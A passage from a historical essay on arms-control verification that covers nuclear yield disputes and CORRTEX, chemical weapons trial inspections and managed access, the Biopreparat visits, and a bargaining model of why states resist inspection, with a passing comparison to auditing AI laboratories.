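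The evidence still did not fully clear the Soviet Union. With Evernden and Marsh's preferred correction, the largest tests after 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected unusual rock or a small error in the formula, and argued that Soviet designers would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Those explanations are plausible but unproved. Long after the Soviet Union's collapse, Ifft wrote that he still did not know whether it had ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States had done so by accident. The evidence never supported the charge of "likely" violations, but nobody has completely disproved it.

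### Private scientists go in first

The obvious way to improve the measurements was to put seismometers inside the Soviet Union. In 1979 the United States had proposed installing one in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and the United States decided that its new technology export controls prevented it from supplying the equipment.

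A private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, got further. In May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site. Scientists from the University of California at San Diego worked on the project. The Soviet Union had a clear political reason to look open, because it was observing a moratorium on its own nuclear tests and wanted the United States to join.

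The stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record during the moratorium, so the Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size near the site. One explosion, equivalent to about ten tons of TNT, appeared clearly on a seismometer 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time. The recordings showed that the ground in Kazakhstan carried high-frequency waves well, which mattered for detecting very small tests, but they could not settle the dispute over explosions more than 10,000 times larger.

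The project proved that the Soviet government would allow American instruments near its main nuclear test site. In 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more stations. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. Van der Vink and Paine treat this as evidence of bad faith, and the inconsistency is hard to explain otherwise. Their own involvement is relevant, though. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, and van der Vink worked for IRIS, a university consortium that arranged its own stations in the Soviet Union in 1988. Van der Vink had also directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so that study isn't independent support for their argument.

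### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions at close range. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, Reagan invited Soviet experts to Nevada in July 1985 to measure an American test with whatever instruments they liked. In March 1986 he proposed an American method, CORRTEX, for routine use by both sides. In January 1987 he asked the Senate to approve the treaty with a reservation that would keep it from taking effect until the two countries agreed on better verification.

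To use CORRTEX, a crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. Equipment at the surface measures how quickly the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave in the same rock, so scientists can work out the yield if they know the rock's properties.

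Officials described CORRTEX as a direct measurement, but it also needs a formula based on past explosions. Misjudging the distance between the bomb and the cable by one metre shifts the estimate for a test near the limit by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which readings the analysts use. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, averaging the readings over one stretch of time gave 110 kilotons, while a narrower stretch gave 60. The analysts knew which stretch to use from experience with similar tests, and they would have had less experience to draw on in Kazakhstan. The administration nevertheless expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons, provided the rock was of a kind Americans had already tested in.

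In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to design the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would measure an explosion at the other's test site. In a statement on the day of the first test, Reagan presented the experiment as a way to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). He added that the United States must keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

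The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The *Washington Post* reported that two CORRTEX cables had measured yields of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the treaty limit. TASS, the Soviet state news agency, reported that distant Soviet seismometers, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, showing that the United States had not violated the limit.

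The mismatch was embarrassing, but the CORRTEX reading of 163 was only about 16 per cent above 140, well inside the method's claimed error. The American negotiator said that the test was clearly below the limit, which was a reasonable reading of the data, but his government had refused to give the Soviet Union the same benefit of the doubt. Both sets of figures came through the press, and a Soviet agency had reason to make the comparison sound as awkward as possible.

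The second explosion, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, was a better test of the seismic methods because the United States had argued for years about yields there. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom combined surface-wave and body-wave readings and estimated 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They gave a factor of uncertainty of 1.28 at the 68 per cent level, which becomes about 1.6 at the 95 per cent level, as the formula for two independent methods predicts. The experiment was meant to promote CORRTEX, but it also produced good evidence for the rival seismic methods, although one explosion can't validate a method and Lynn Sykes had already concluded that the Soviet Union was complying.

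Further evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent ones, and the yields estimated from those recordings all agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. The US government had yields for six more tests, one from the Soviet half of the joint experiment and five older ones. It refused to release them, although a Soviet official reportedly said his side did not object.

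The joint experiment led to new verification rules. Each country gained the right to use CORRTEX on any test above 50 kilotons, to send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons, and to record certain tests at three seismic stations on the other's territory. In 1963, the two governments had failed to agree on a handful of inspections a year. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December. Soviet scientists monitored two American tests under the new rules before testing ended, but American scientists monitored none because the last Soviet test had taken place in October, before the treaty took effect.

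### Did the experiment build confidence or buy time?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was a pretext. In their account, officials who wanted to keep testing exaggerated the weakness of seismology and then promoted CORRTEX, a method that could not lead to a complete ban. CORRTEX requires a cable in the ground beside the bomb, so it can't detect secret tests, and any test under a complete ban would be secret.

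Frank Gaffney, who opposed a test ban and had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in September 1988 that officials hoping to slow the move towards a ban saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. He explained that the more time negotiators spent on it, the easier it would be to resist demands for an end to testing. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* something similar.

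These statements show that some officials saw an advantage in delay, but not that everyone who distrusted seismology was pretending. An official who sincerely believed that the Soviet Union cheated would also have asked for inspections at the test site. The administration was also open about wanting to keep testing, and Reagan repeated this on the day of the Nevada experiment.

Ifft gives the experiment more credit. He reports that both sides were satisfied with the results and gained confidence that they could verify the treaty. Participants often praise it too. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. In a letter published in the center's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, scientists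 from the Russian laboratory at Snezhinsk credit the experiment with starting cooperation that eventually involved thousands of people on both sides.

These are the recollections of participants who were glad they took part. They are good evidence that the scientists came to trust one another, but weaker evidence that the experiment changed votes in the Senate. The treaty's adoption of CORRTEX is firmer evidence that the experiment influenced the negotiators. The Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote after twice failing to complete ratification, but the Cold War was also ending. President George H. W. Bush's administration had stopped alleging "likely" violations in February 1990, which must have made approval easier.

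The two accounts are more compatible than they look, because they concern different questions. The experiment helped settle whether each country could measure the other's large explosions. It also closed the gap in the treaty's original data exchange by giving scientists a yield they had measured themselves instead of one they had to take on trust. But the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a few such measurements at each site would have been enough to calibrate the seismometers. After that, neither country would have needed to send crews to drill holes beside the other's bombs. Insisting on routine use of CORRTEX is therefore harder to justify on technical grounds than the experiment.

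Later events also support the charge of delay. In September 1987 the two governments agreed that better verification of the existing treaties would lead to further limits and eventually to an end to testing. Opponents of a complete ban then obtained the inspections they had asked for. But when the Bush administration sent the treaty to the Senate, it said it would need to see the new rules working for an unspecified period before considering further restrictions.

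### The complete ban and the Senate vote of 1999

The two countries stopped testing without waiting for that period to end. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a Soviet moratorium in October 1991, and Congress imposed an American one a year later. Monitoring was improving too, and by 1993 American and Russian scientists were installing a network of about 20 seismic stations across the former Soviet Union, with a similar number in the United States sending data to Russia. Van der Vink and Paine expected the network to provide the technical basis for verifying a complete ban. They thought a ban still depended on whether the United States was willing to give up testing.

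The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size, opened for signature in September 1996. The United States signed it that month, but the US Senate rejected it in October 1999. The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors have ratified it. According to the Congressional Research Service, 35 had done so by early 2008.

A complete ban is harder to monitor than a 150-kiloton limit because the monitoring side must find small explosions and distinguish them from earthquakes and mining blasts, rather than measure large ones. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismologists could do this with high confidence above 10 kilotons. Below that, a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which can make the low-frequency signal 70 times smaller. High-frequency signals shrink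 less, perhaps seven to ten times, so instruments closer to the site would help. Below one or two kilotons, the office found no convincing evidence that seismologists could reliably identify a muffled test.

By 1999, supporters of the ban argued that monitoring had improved enough to make undetected tests difficult, and that any test that escaped detection would be too small to alter the strategic balance. Opponents saw many ways to evade detection and feared that a few secret tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage. Better seismometers could narrow this disagreement but not end it, because it was partly about what a country could learn from a very small explosion. Harold Agnew, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had told a congressman in 1977 that secret tests below five or ten kilotons had relatively little military importance. His view supports the case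 for the ban, but he was writing about the two superpowers, which already had advanced weapons. A country building its first bombs might learn much more from a small test.

The other large dispute was over America's own weapons. The Clinton administration planned to maintain them without explosions through a young programme of laboratory research and computer simulation, and promised to spend $45 billion on it over ten years. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, said the only way to be sure the weapons worked was to test them. Six former defence secretaries warned that after decades without testing, the country would depend on designers who had never tested a weapon.

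Kennedy had given four assurances to win support for the 1963 treaty. Bill Clinton offered six for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, including that he would be willing to withdraw from it if the government could no longer certify an important weapon as safe and reliable. But Clinton was asking senators to permanently give up underground testing, which the 1963 treaty had still allowed. Senator John Warner said that he wanted proof "beyond any reasonable doubt" before agreeing to that. His doubts were about American warheads, so even perfect monitoring of Russia and China could not have provided that proof.

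## Trial inspections of chemical plants and biological laboratories, 1986 to 2001

Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but a chemical reactor or a flask of bacteria gives off no such signal. To find out what a rival is making, a government has to send in inspectors or wait for a defector. In the late 1980s, governments practised inspections on their own chemical plants while they negotiated a ban on chemical weapons. In 1991, American and British specialists toured Soviet biological laboratories, and a Soviet team then toured American ones. These inspections involved scientists, private companies and trade secrets, so they resemble an audit of an AI laboratory more closely than anything in the history of nuclear testing does.

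### Practice runs at chemical plants

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas in war but lets countries make and store it. In the 1980s, diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva were drafting a treaty to ban production as well. A similar ban on biological weapons, in force since 1975, had no inspections. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) explains that the United States and Britain would not accept a chemical weapons treaty without inspections, partly because armies had repeatedly used chemical weapons and thought them more useful than biological ones.

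Verifying a ban on chemical weapons means inspecting civilian industry, because a plant that makes pesticides may also be able to make ingredients for nerve agents, and a modern multi-purpose plant can switch products quickly. The negotiators sorted chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covered weapons agents and other high-risk chemicals, Schedule 2 covered risky chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covered chemicals that industry used in large amounts.

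In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections, which would let one country demand an inspection of any site in another, at any time, with no right of refusal. According to Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, the proposal shocked other governments, which were used to checking treaties from a distance. Hardly anyone had inspected chemical companies, except in West Germany, where inspectors from the Western European Union, a defence alliance, had visited chemical plants since 1956.

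The Netherlands held a workshop with a trial inspection in 1986, and Australia also ran an early trial. In February 1988 the Soviet Union formally proposed trials on a larger scale, and the negotiating committee wrote common guidelines for them. Each government would inspect plants on its own territory and report what it learned. Bernauer lists 18 countries that had submitted results by the end of 1989, including the United States, the Soviet Union, both Germanys, Brazil and Japan.

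Most of the trials took place at plants that made or used Schedule 2 chemicals. At multi-purpose sites, the inspectors struggled to work out which tanks, pipes and buildings counted as the facility, and the draft agreement on rules for each plant did not suit these sites. Some of the instruments the inspectors needed did not exist yet. The trials also suggested that auditing a plant's records could reduce the need for chemical samples. Companies had reason to prefer audits because a sample can reveal a product's recipe.

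These findings were useful, but they covered only procedure. A government that inspects volunteer facilities in its own country learns how long inspections take and where the rules are vague, but not how often foreign inspectors would detect cheating.

The trials also informed a debate about which plants to inspect. Under the draft treaty, routine inspectors would visit only declared plants, and no Schedule 3 plants. West Germany proposed "ad hoc checks", in which the treaty's staff would pick plants at random from a national register and spend a few hours looking for undeclared chemicals. West Germany tested its own proposal at a West German plant in June 1989 and reported that a short check could show with a high degree of certainty that a plant was doing nothing illegal.

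Britain preferred to let governments choose the targets, including military sites, under a quota like the one that had divided the test-ban negotiators in 1963. Critics said that the German plan would waste inspections on thousands of irrelevant plants, and that the British plan was a challenge inspection under another name. The final treaty adopted part of the German plan by extending routine inspections to Schedule 3 plants and to many other plants that make organic chemicals.

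### How managed access works

Military sites were harder to inspect because they held legitimate secrets. Suppose a country accuses its neighbour of hiding nerve gas at a factory that really makes radar. The neighbour can prove its innocence by giving inspectors full access, but then they learn about the radar, and refusing access makes it look guilty.

Over two years, Britain held six practice challenge inspections at its own government sites, including conventional ammunition facilities, with officials playing both inspectors and hosts. The defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that the aim was to see whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its legitimate secrets (Hansard, *HC Deb 29 November 1990 vol 181 c482W*, 1990). Britain gave the negotiators in Geneva a 25-page analysis of the results in July 1990. A report on two joint inspections with Germany followed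 in February 1991, and one on civil chemical plants that June, according to a list of British papers compiled by CBW Events.

The solution was managed access, a set of rules that let the host shield unrelated secrets while still giving evidence on the question at hand. The final treaty's Verification Annex sets out how it works, and the radar factory can serve as an example:

1. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. Once at the site, they watch the exits and check departing vehicles, so that nobody can drive the evidence away.
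2. The host briefs the inspectors and tells them which areas are sensitive. The two sides then negotiate over access.
3. The host may remove secret papers, log off computers and put shrouds over equipment. A cloth over a radar antenna hides its design, but an inspector can still see that it is the wrong shape for a chemical reactor.
4. The host may restrict the analysis of samples. The instrument then reports only whether a banned or controlled chemical, or something it breaks down into, is present. It does not list everything else in the sample.
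5. If the site has many sensitive buildings, the host may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of them. The host cannot know in advance which doors it will have to open.
6. For anything still hidden, the host must make every reasonable effort to provide other evidence. It might lift one corner of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The inspection may last up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it.

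The fifth step is the easiest to put a number on. If a site has *N* buildings, *k* of them contain illegal work and the inspectors choose *m* at random, their chance of entering at least one guilty building is:

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)

If inspectors choose ten of 40 buildings at random, their chance of visiting at least one that contains illegal work is 25 per cent if there is one such building and 59 per cent if there are three. Choosing 20 buildings raises these chances to 50 and 88 per cent. Random choice therefore works better against a programme spread across several buildings than against one hidden in a single building. These figures assume that inspectors recognise the illegal work when they see it and have no tip about where to look. A good tip from a defector could improve their chances more than visiting ten extra buildings would.

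The treaty text changed a great deal between the trials and the final version. The draft of August 1989, which Bernauer reprints, gave inspectors whatever access they thought necessary. The word "unimpeded" was in square brackets because governments had not agreed on it. A host could point out sensitive areas, but the inspectors decided how far to respect its wishes. The final text gives the host the right to protect those areas but requires it to offer other evidence in return.

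The British trials probably helped bring this about, because they tested almost exactly that bargain before the negotiators accepted it. Another cause was that the United States had begun to worry about foreigners inspecting its own secret sites. By 1991 it had retreated from its demand for access anywhere at any time. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit office, still listed challenge inspections among the unresolved issues.

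Managed access solved the diplomatic problem, but nobody knew whether inspectors would detect cheating under it, because a guilty host could also use shrouds to hide evidence. In 1999, Smithson noted that no country had yet requested a challenge inspection.

### The Wyoming memorandum

In the national trials, governments inspected their own facilities. On 23 September 1989, in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed a memorandum that would let each country inspect the other's. Its stated purpose was to make the chemical treaty easier to negotiate, sign and ratify.

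In the first phase, each side would tell the other how large its chemical weapons stockpile was, what kinds of weapons it held, and where it made and stored them. Each would also choose some of its weapons sites and two industrial plants for the other side to visit. To protect a few secret depots, a government could temporarily hide the location of up to 2 per cent of its stockpile.

The second phase was much tougher. At least four months before negotiators initialled the treaty, the two sides would exchange detailed inventories and identify every laboratory and test site built or used since 1946 to develop chemical weapons. Each side could then inspect up to five declared storage or production sites of its choice and make up to five challenge inspections elsewhere.

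The memorandum also let each country request updated figures and make five more challenge inspections after the treaty was signed, while the two legislatures were debating it. A senator who doubted the Soviet declaration would thus have new evidence before voting. The Joint Verification Experiment, by contrast, took place 14 years after the leaders signed the nuclear treaty it was meant to rescue.

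The governments exchanged their first data in December 1989 and began the visits, but the second phase was delayed until 1994, after both had signed the treaty. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a US government summary, says they completed the exchanges and experiments. The Federation of American Scientists says this work gave the US agency for on-site inspection valuable experience.

The exchange of trial inspections seems to have done more to train inspectors than to build trust. It did not remove American doubts about Russia, and in 2002 President George W. Bush refused to certify that Russia was complying with its chemical and biological commitments.

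### Industry and the Senate

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. The US Senate approved it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26; 34 votes against would have blocked it. The treaty entered into force five days later.

Opponents had argued that foreign inspectors would steal American trade secrets and burden thousands of small firms, while the worst offenders would stay outside the treaty. The argument about trade secrets was hard to make because the large chemical producers disagreed with it. Their trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had followed the negotiations for years and lobbied for ratification. Its members also stood to lose money if the United States did not join, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it.

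Bernauer predicted in 1990 that trial inspections would make intrusive checks more acceptable to industry, and the association's support fits that prediction. But the trade restrictions would have given companies a reason to support the treaty even without the trials. The Senate's Republican leader also influenced the vote by backing the treaty after he won concessions from the Clinton administration.

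Some of those concessions weakened the inspections. The 1989 draft had proposed sending samples abroad to at least two approved laboratories when necessary, but the Senate insisted that no sample taken in the United States could leave the country for analysis. The law that put the treaty into effect, which Congress did not pass until October 1998, also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

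By June 1999 the United States still had not declared its industrial plants, which Smithson calls a violation of the treaty. Some other governments threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until it did. American escorts could also be obstructive. When one international team arrived with the wrong electrical adapter, the escorts refused to lend it the right one or let it buy one at a nearby shop, saying that nobody had approved a new adapter for inspections.

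Even so, the treaty's inspectors had by then carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries, including 120 at commercial plants. Nine countries had closed or destroyed more than 60 poison gas factories between them.

### Inside Biopreparat

The biological visits came about because Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989 and described a huge secret weapons programme. It belonged largely to Biopreparat, which the Soviet government had set up in 1973 as a civilian cover for weapons work. The Soviet Union had joined the ban on biological weapons, so the whole programme was illegal.

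David Kelly, a British biologist who took part in the visits, wrote the fullest account of them, *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). He says that the American and British governments already had a good deal of intelligence about the programme, but that Pasechnik's evidence was the first to get their leaders' attention. President George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1990 invited a joint team to visit Biopreparat.

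The governments argued for months over the number of sites, the length of each visit, how visitors could record what they saw and which vaccinations they needed. An American member of the team told PBS that he and his colleagues flew to London in mid-December expecting to leave for Moscow within a day or two. Soviet officials stalled them for two weeks, and they went home for the holidays. Kelly says the delay gave the Soviet side time to clean up the laboratories and prepare cover stories.

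The team visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts claimed that quarantine rules prevented them from opening the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted to studying smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, officials said that test chambers built to withstand explosions were for agricultural projects and that sealed milling machines were for grinding salt.

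The visits worked fairly well for detection. The experts knew what to look for, a defector had told them where to look, and they found equipment and research that the hosts could not explain. But they could not take samples freely or examine documents, and they did not have time to follow up what they saw. Although a visit can show that a host's explanation is false, it cannot force the host to give a true one, and the Soviet government still denied everything.

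### The Soviet team in America

The Soviet Union wanted to see American laboratories in return. President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, but the Los Angeles Times article *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* says that Soviet officials assumed it had continued despite the ban. In December 1991 a team of 13 visited a vaccine company in Pennsylvania and three sites that had belonged to the old programme, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, Dugway in Utah and Pine Bluff in Arkansas.

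Ken Alibek (then Kanatjan Alibekov), who had directed the effort to hide the Soviet programme from foreign visitors, was the senior Biopreparat official in the group. He says in *Biohazard* that an intelligence officer showed the team satellite photographs before it left and pointed out a suspicious round building at Fort Detrick. Alibek had pushed to close the Soviet programme, but the briefing made him wonder whether he had been wrong.

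When the Soviet team asked to see the round building, the Americans said there was nothing there. The visitors insisted and found a cone-shaped shed containing a heap of grey powder, which the Americans said was salt for winter roads. A Soviet colonel tasted it and confirmed that it was salt. Eleven months earlier, Soviet officials in Leningrad had also cited salt to explain suspicious equipment, but their explanation was false. Visitors could have distinguished the true explanation from the false one only by checking.

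Other parts of the tour also reassured Alibek. The American anthrax vaccine operation was plainly too small to make weapons. It had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet Union had two thousand.

Alibek says that Yury Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, told another member of the team to come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons, whatever he saw. If this is true, Kalinin had decided the findings before the inspectors left.

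The evidence for that order is weak. Alibek heard about it only from the colleague, Grigory Shcherbakov. When Alibek published the story, he was living in the United States and working at a biotechnology company with his former host from Fort Detrick, so he had reason to tell it in a way that flattered the Americans.

Kelly's account supports part of it. He confirms the trip and the sites, and says the Soviet side afterwards claimed the United States was keeping a "mothballed" capability it could restart. This conclusion was much harsher than Alibek's own and was the sort Kalinin is supposed to have wanted, but that does not prove Kalinin ordered it.

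The Soviet claim also had some physical evidence behind it. According to Kelly, the visitors saw old fermenters and derelict weapons-filling lines at Pine Bluff, partly dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick and working test grids at Dugway. Kelly thought these were remnants of a defunct programme and that the Soviet side was simply trying to match the Western accusation. A suspicious officer could have sincerely disagreed, because the visit showed that the equipment existed but not whether anyone meant to use it again.

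### The Trilateral Statement and its collapse

The Soviet Union broke up during the trip, and Alibek's group learned of it from American television. Boris Yeltsin's new Russian government was more willing to admit what the Soviet government had done, and in September 1992 it issued a joint statement with the United States and Britain on biological weapons.

Russia said it had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines and dissolved the military department in charge. It agreed to let the other two countries visit any non-military biological site at any time, as long as commercial secrets were protected. Six working groups were to settle the details, including how to judge whether a site's equipment suited its declared purpose.

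In 1993 and 1994, Western teams returned to Russia, and Russian teams visited American and British sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. But Russia never fully accounted for the old programme and would not open its military biological laboratories. The visits stopped, and Kelly judged that the agreement had "failed dramatically".

He blames Russia, and he is surely right on the central point, since Russia withheld the sites that mattered most. He also notes that Western leaders limited how hard they pushed because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev and then Yeltsin. The visits to companies also led American drug makers to see inspectors as a threat to their secrets, which was a problem when governments tried to write inspections into the biological treaty.

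### From VEREX to the rejection of 2001

While the trilateral process was getting started, the members of the biological treaty set up a group called VEREX, short for verification experts, to carry out a wider study. It first met in Geneva in the spring of 1992 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. According to the United Nations report on the group, its task was to examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The measures had to help show whether a country was developing or keeping germs in types or amounts it could not justify.

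VEREX examined 21 measures, including satellite photographs, declarations, and interviews, audits and sampling at the site. Some governments contributed practical trials, including a joint Canadian and Dutch inspection of a large vaccine plant and a British inspection of a pharmaceutical pilot plant. In 1993 the group reported that no single measure could reliably separate banned work from permitted work, but that combinations of measures could increase confidence that countries were complying. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits and investigations to the treaty.

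Tóth had written a compromise text by the spring of 2001, but the United States rejected it on 25 July. American officials said that the text would not detect or deter a determined cheat, because a country could hide a weapons programme in any of a vast number of ordinary laboratories. They also said that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American research on defences against germ attack, and that other countries might use the protocol to attack Western controls on the export of sensitive equipment. Many governments had expected Washington to criticize the draft. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that few had expected it to reject the negotiations as well.

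The protocol's supporters argued that with visits, a country that cheated would have more to hide and would face more people entitled to ask about it, though they did not claim that visits would catch every violation. They also pointed out that the text had become weaker partly because Tóth had accepted American demands, which made it harder for him to resist other countries that wanted to weaken it further. This complaint has some merit, because the United States had helped to limit the visits and then rejected the protocol on the grounds that the visits would achieve too little.

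A protocol would also have given governments a way to settle accusations. Rissanen (2002) argued in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* that it would have left less room for unsupported charges and let governments act together against proven violators. The United States instead proposed measures that relied on national criminal laws and voluntary clarification. Rissanen thought these inadequate because they gave the country under investigation control over the area in question.

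That September, the *New York Times* reported that secret American biodefence projects had come close to the treaty's limits. According to Rissanen's diplomatic sources, the United States had left this work out of the annual declarations that treaty members make to one another. The report supported arguments on both sides. The United States did have defensive secrets that visitors might have exposed, but another country that learned of the projects without an explanation could easily have mistaken them for a weapons programme.

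### Why the chemical trials went further

The chemical and biological efforts took place in the same years and involved the same governments, so better relations between Moscow and the West can't explain the difference between them.

The most important reason is probably that inspectors in the chemical trials were not accusing anyone. Neither superpower hid that it had chemical weapons, and they exchanged figures on their stockpiles in 1989. An inspector who found nerve gas at a declared depot was confirming what the host had said. The Soviet Union, however, had denied having any biological weapons, and its programme violated a treaty already in force, so staff at Obolensk could not answer inspectors honestly without admitting the violation.

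The drafters in Geneva could also use the results of the chemical trials to revise the inspection rules. If inspectors could not decide where a facility began and ended, for example, the drafters could rewrite the rule. The visitors to Biopreparat had no inspection rules to improve, because the biological treaty did not contain any and the protocol talks did not begin until four years after the first visit.

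Biological weapons are also harder to police than chemical ones. A useful military stock of nerve agent weighs many tons, so negotiators could set limits by quantity. A small vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days or weeks, and the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. The American objections of 2001 relied heavily on this difference, and they are strong where a country keeps its programme small. In 1991, however, the visitors recognized the Soviet programme despite the preparations to hide it. The obstacle then was that the Soviet Union would not admit to the programme and the visitors' governments would not insist that it do so.

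Companies also mattered in both cases. American chemical firms wanted the chemical weapons treaty and had a financial reason to support it. Drug companies had more valuable secrets to protect and would have gained little from the biological weapons protocol.

The chemical trial inspections contributed most clearly to the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, especially those on managed access. This does not prove that the trials produced the treaty itself. Most governments that volunteered their factories already wanted an agreement, and the United States had its own reasons to get rid of an ageing stockpile.

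The biological visits left a smaller legacy. Kelly says their lessons influenced British ideas for the protocol and, indirectly, the methods of the United Nations inspectors who began searching for Iraq's biological weapons in 1991.

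## Why states fear inspection: Iraq, Iran and the research on transparency

Soviet officials kept visitors out of parts of Obolensk to hide an illegal weapons programme. Iraq, by contrast, had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the late 1990s, and American officials assumed it was hiding illegal weapons programmes too. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, resisted because he feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him.

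Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as one example in a general theory of why states seldom limit their weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals who can foresee how an arms race will end could in principle agree on that outcome now and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect it, and they set out to explain why states refuse.

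### The trade-off as a bargaining problem

The model has two states, A and B, and A wants to stop B from building up its arms. In each round, A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing, such as territory or influence. B can accept the offer and still invest secretly in arms. If the investment succeeds, both states know at once and B can demand a bigger share. If it fails, A finds out about the attempt only some of the time. A can also stop bargaining and act against B at some loss to itself, for example by invading, imposing sanctions, supporting a coup or building up its own arms.

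If B admits inspectors, any cheating becomes easier to detect. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help A in a conflict, such as where B's defences are weak. This is the transparency-security trade-off, which Khrushchev complained about when he rejected Open Skies.

In a deal, B gives up arming and A offers it a larger share in return. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal with inspections must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that B must have more to lose than to gain from cheating:

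d × [p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × (N − P) − k

*p* is the chance that an investment in arms succeeds, *t* is the chance that A detects a failed investment, and *k* is the cost of investing. *N* is what B expects once it is armed, and *P* is what it expects if A catches and punishes it. *S* is what the deal saves the two states compared with that punishment. Both states value the future slightly less than the present, so *d* is a little below 1. The left side is the most B can lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is B's expected gain from arming, minus the cost.

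The security requirement is that A must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Rearranged slightly, it is:

W(t) + [p × N + (1 − p) × V − k/d] ≤ T

*W(t)* is what A could get from a conflict after inspections good enough to detect cheating with probability *t*. The part in brackets is what B could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming, where *V* stands for B's prospects without a deal. *T* is the total value the two states have to divide. If their alternatives add up to more than *T*, no division can satisfy both states.

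Suppose *T* is 100 points, *d* is 0.9, *p* is 0.1 and *k* is 1. Without a deal, A responds to B's arming with an arms race that leaves A with 55 points and B with 40, and wastes the other 5. A successful investment would give B 80 points. A can't detect B's arming with satellites and spies alone. Suppose also that inspections good enough to catch every attempt would shift 10 points from B to A in any conflict, and that weaker inspections would shift proportionately fewer.

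| Chance of detection | B's expected loss from cheating | B's expected gain from cheating | Sum of the two states' alternatives | Requirement that fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.26 | 2.78 | 99.9 | Transparency |
| 50% | 2.48 | 3.05 | 102.9 | Both |
| 70% | 3.29 | 3.23 | 104.9 | Security |
| 100% | 4.50 | 3.50 | 107.9 | Security |

Deterring B takes a detection rate of at least 68 per cent, but B is safe from A only if the rate is 21 per cent or less. No detection rate meets both conditions, so there is no deal, even though a deal would save 5 points. If perfect inspections shifted 2 points instead of 10, any detection rate above about 56 per cent would meet both.

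Negotiators can therefore make a deal possible by reducing what inspectors learn by accident, even if inspectors get no better at detecting cheating. Managed access was an attempt to do this by shrouding equipment. Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections reveal nothing of military use, some level of inspection will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. Their model gives similar results when both states can arm, and a severe enough trade-off between transparency and security for either state can prevent agreement.

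The model suggests that a host gains nothing by accepting an audit before an agreement. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal B stays closed, even though A already knows B is arming. Opening up would only help A in a conflict, so A would offer B less or attack it.

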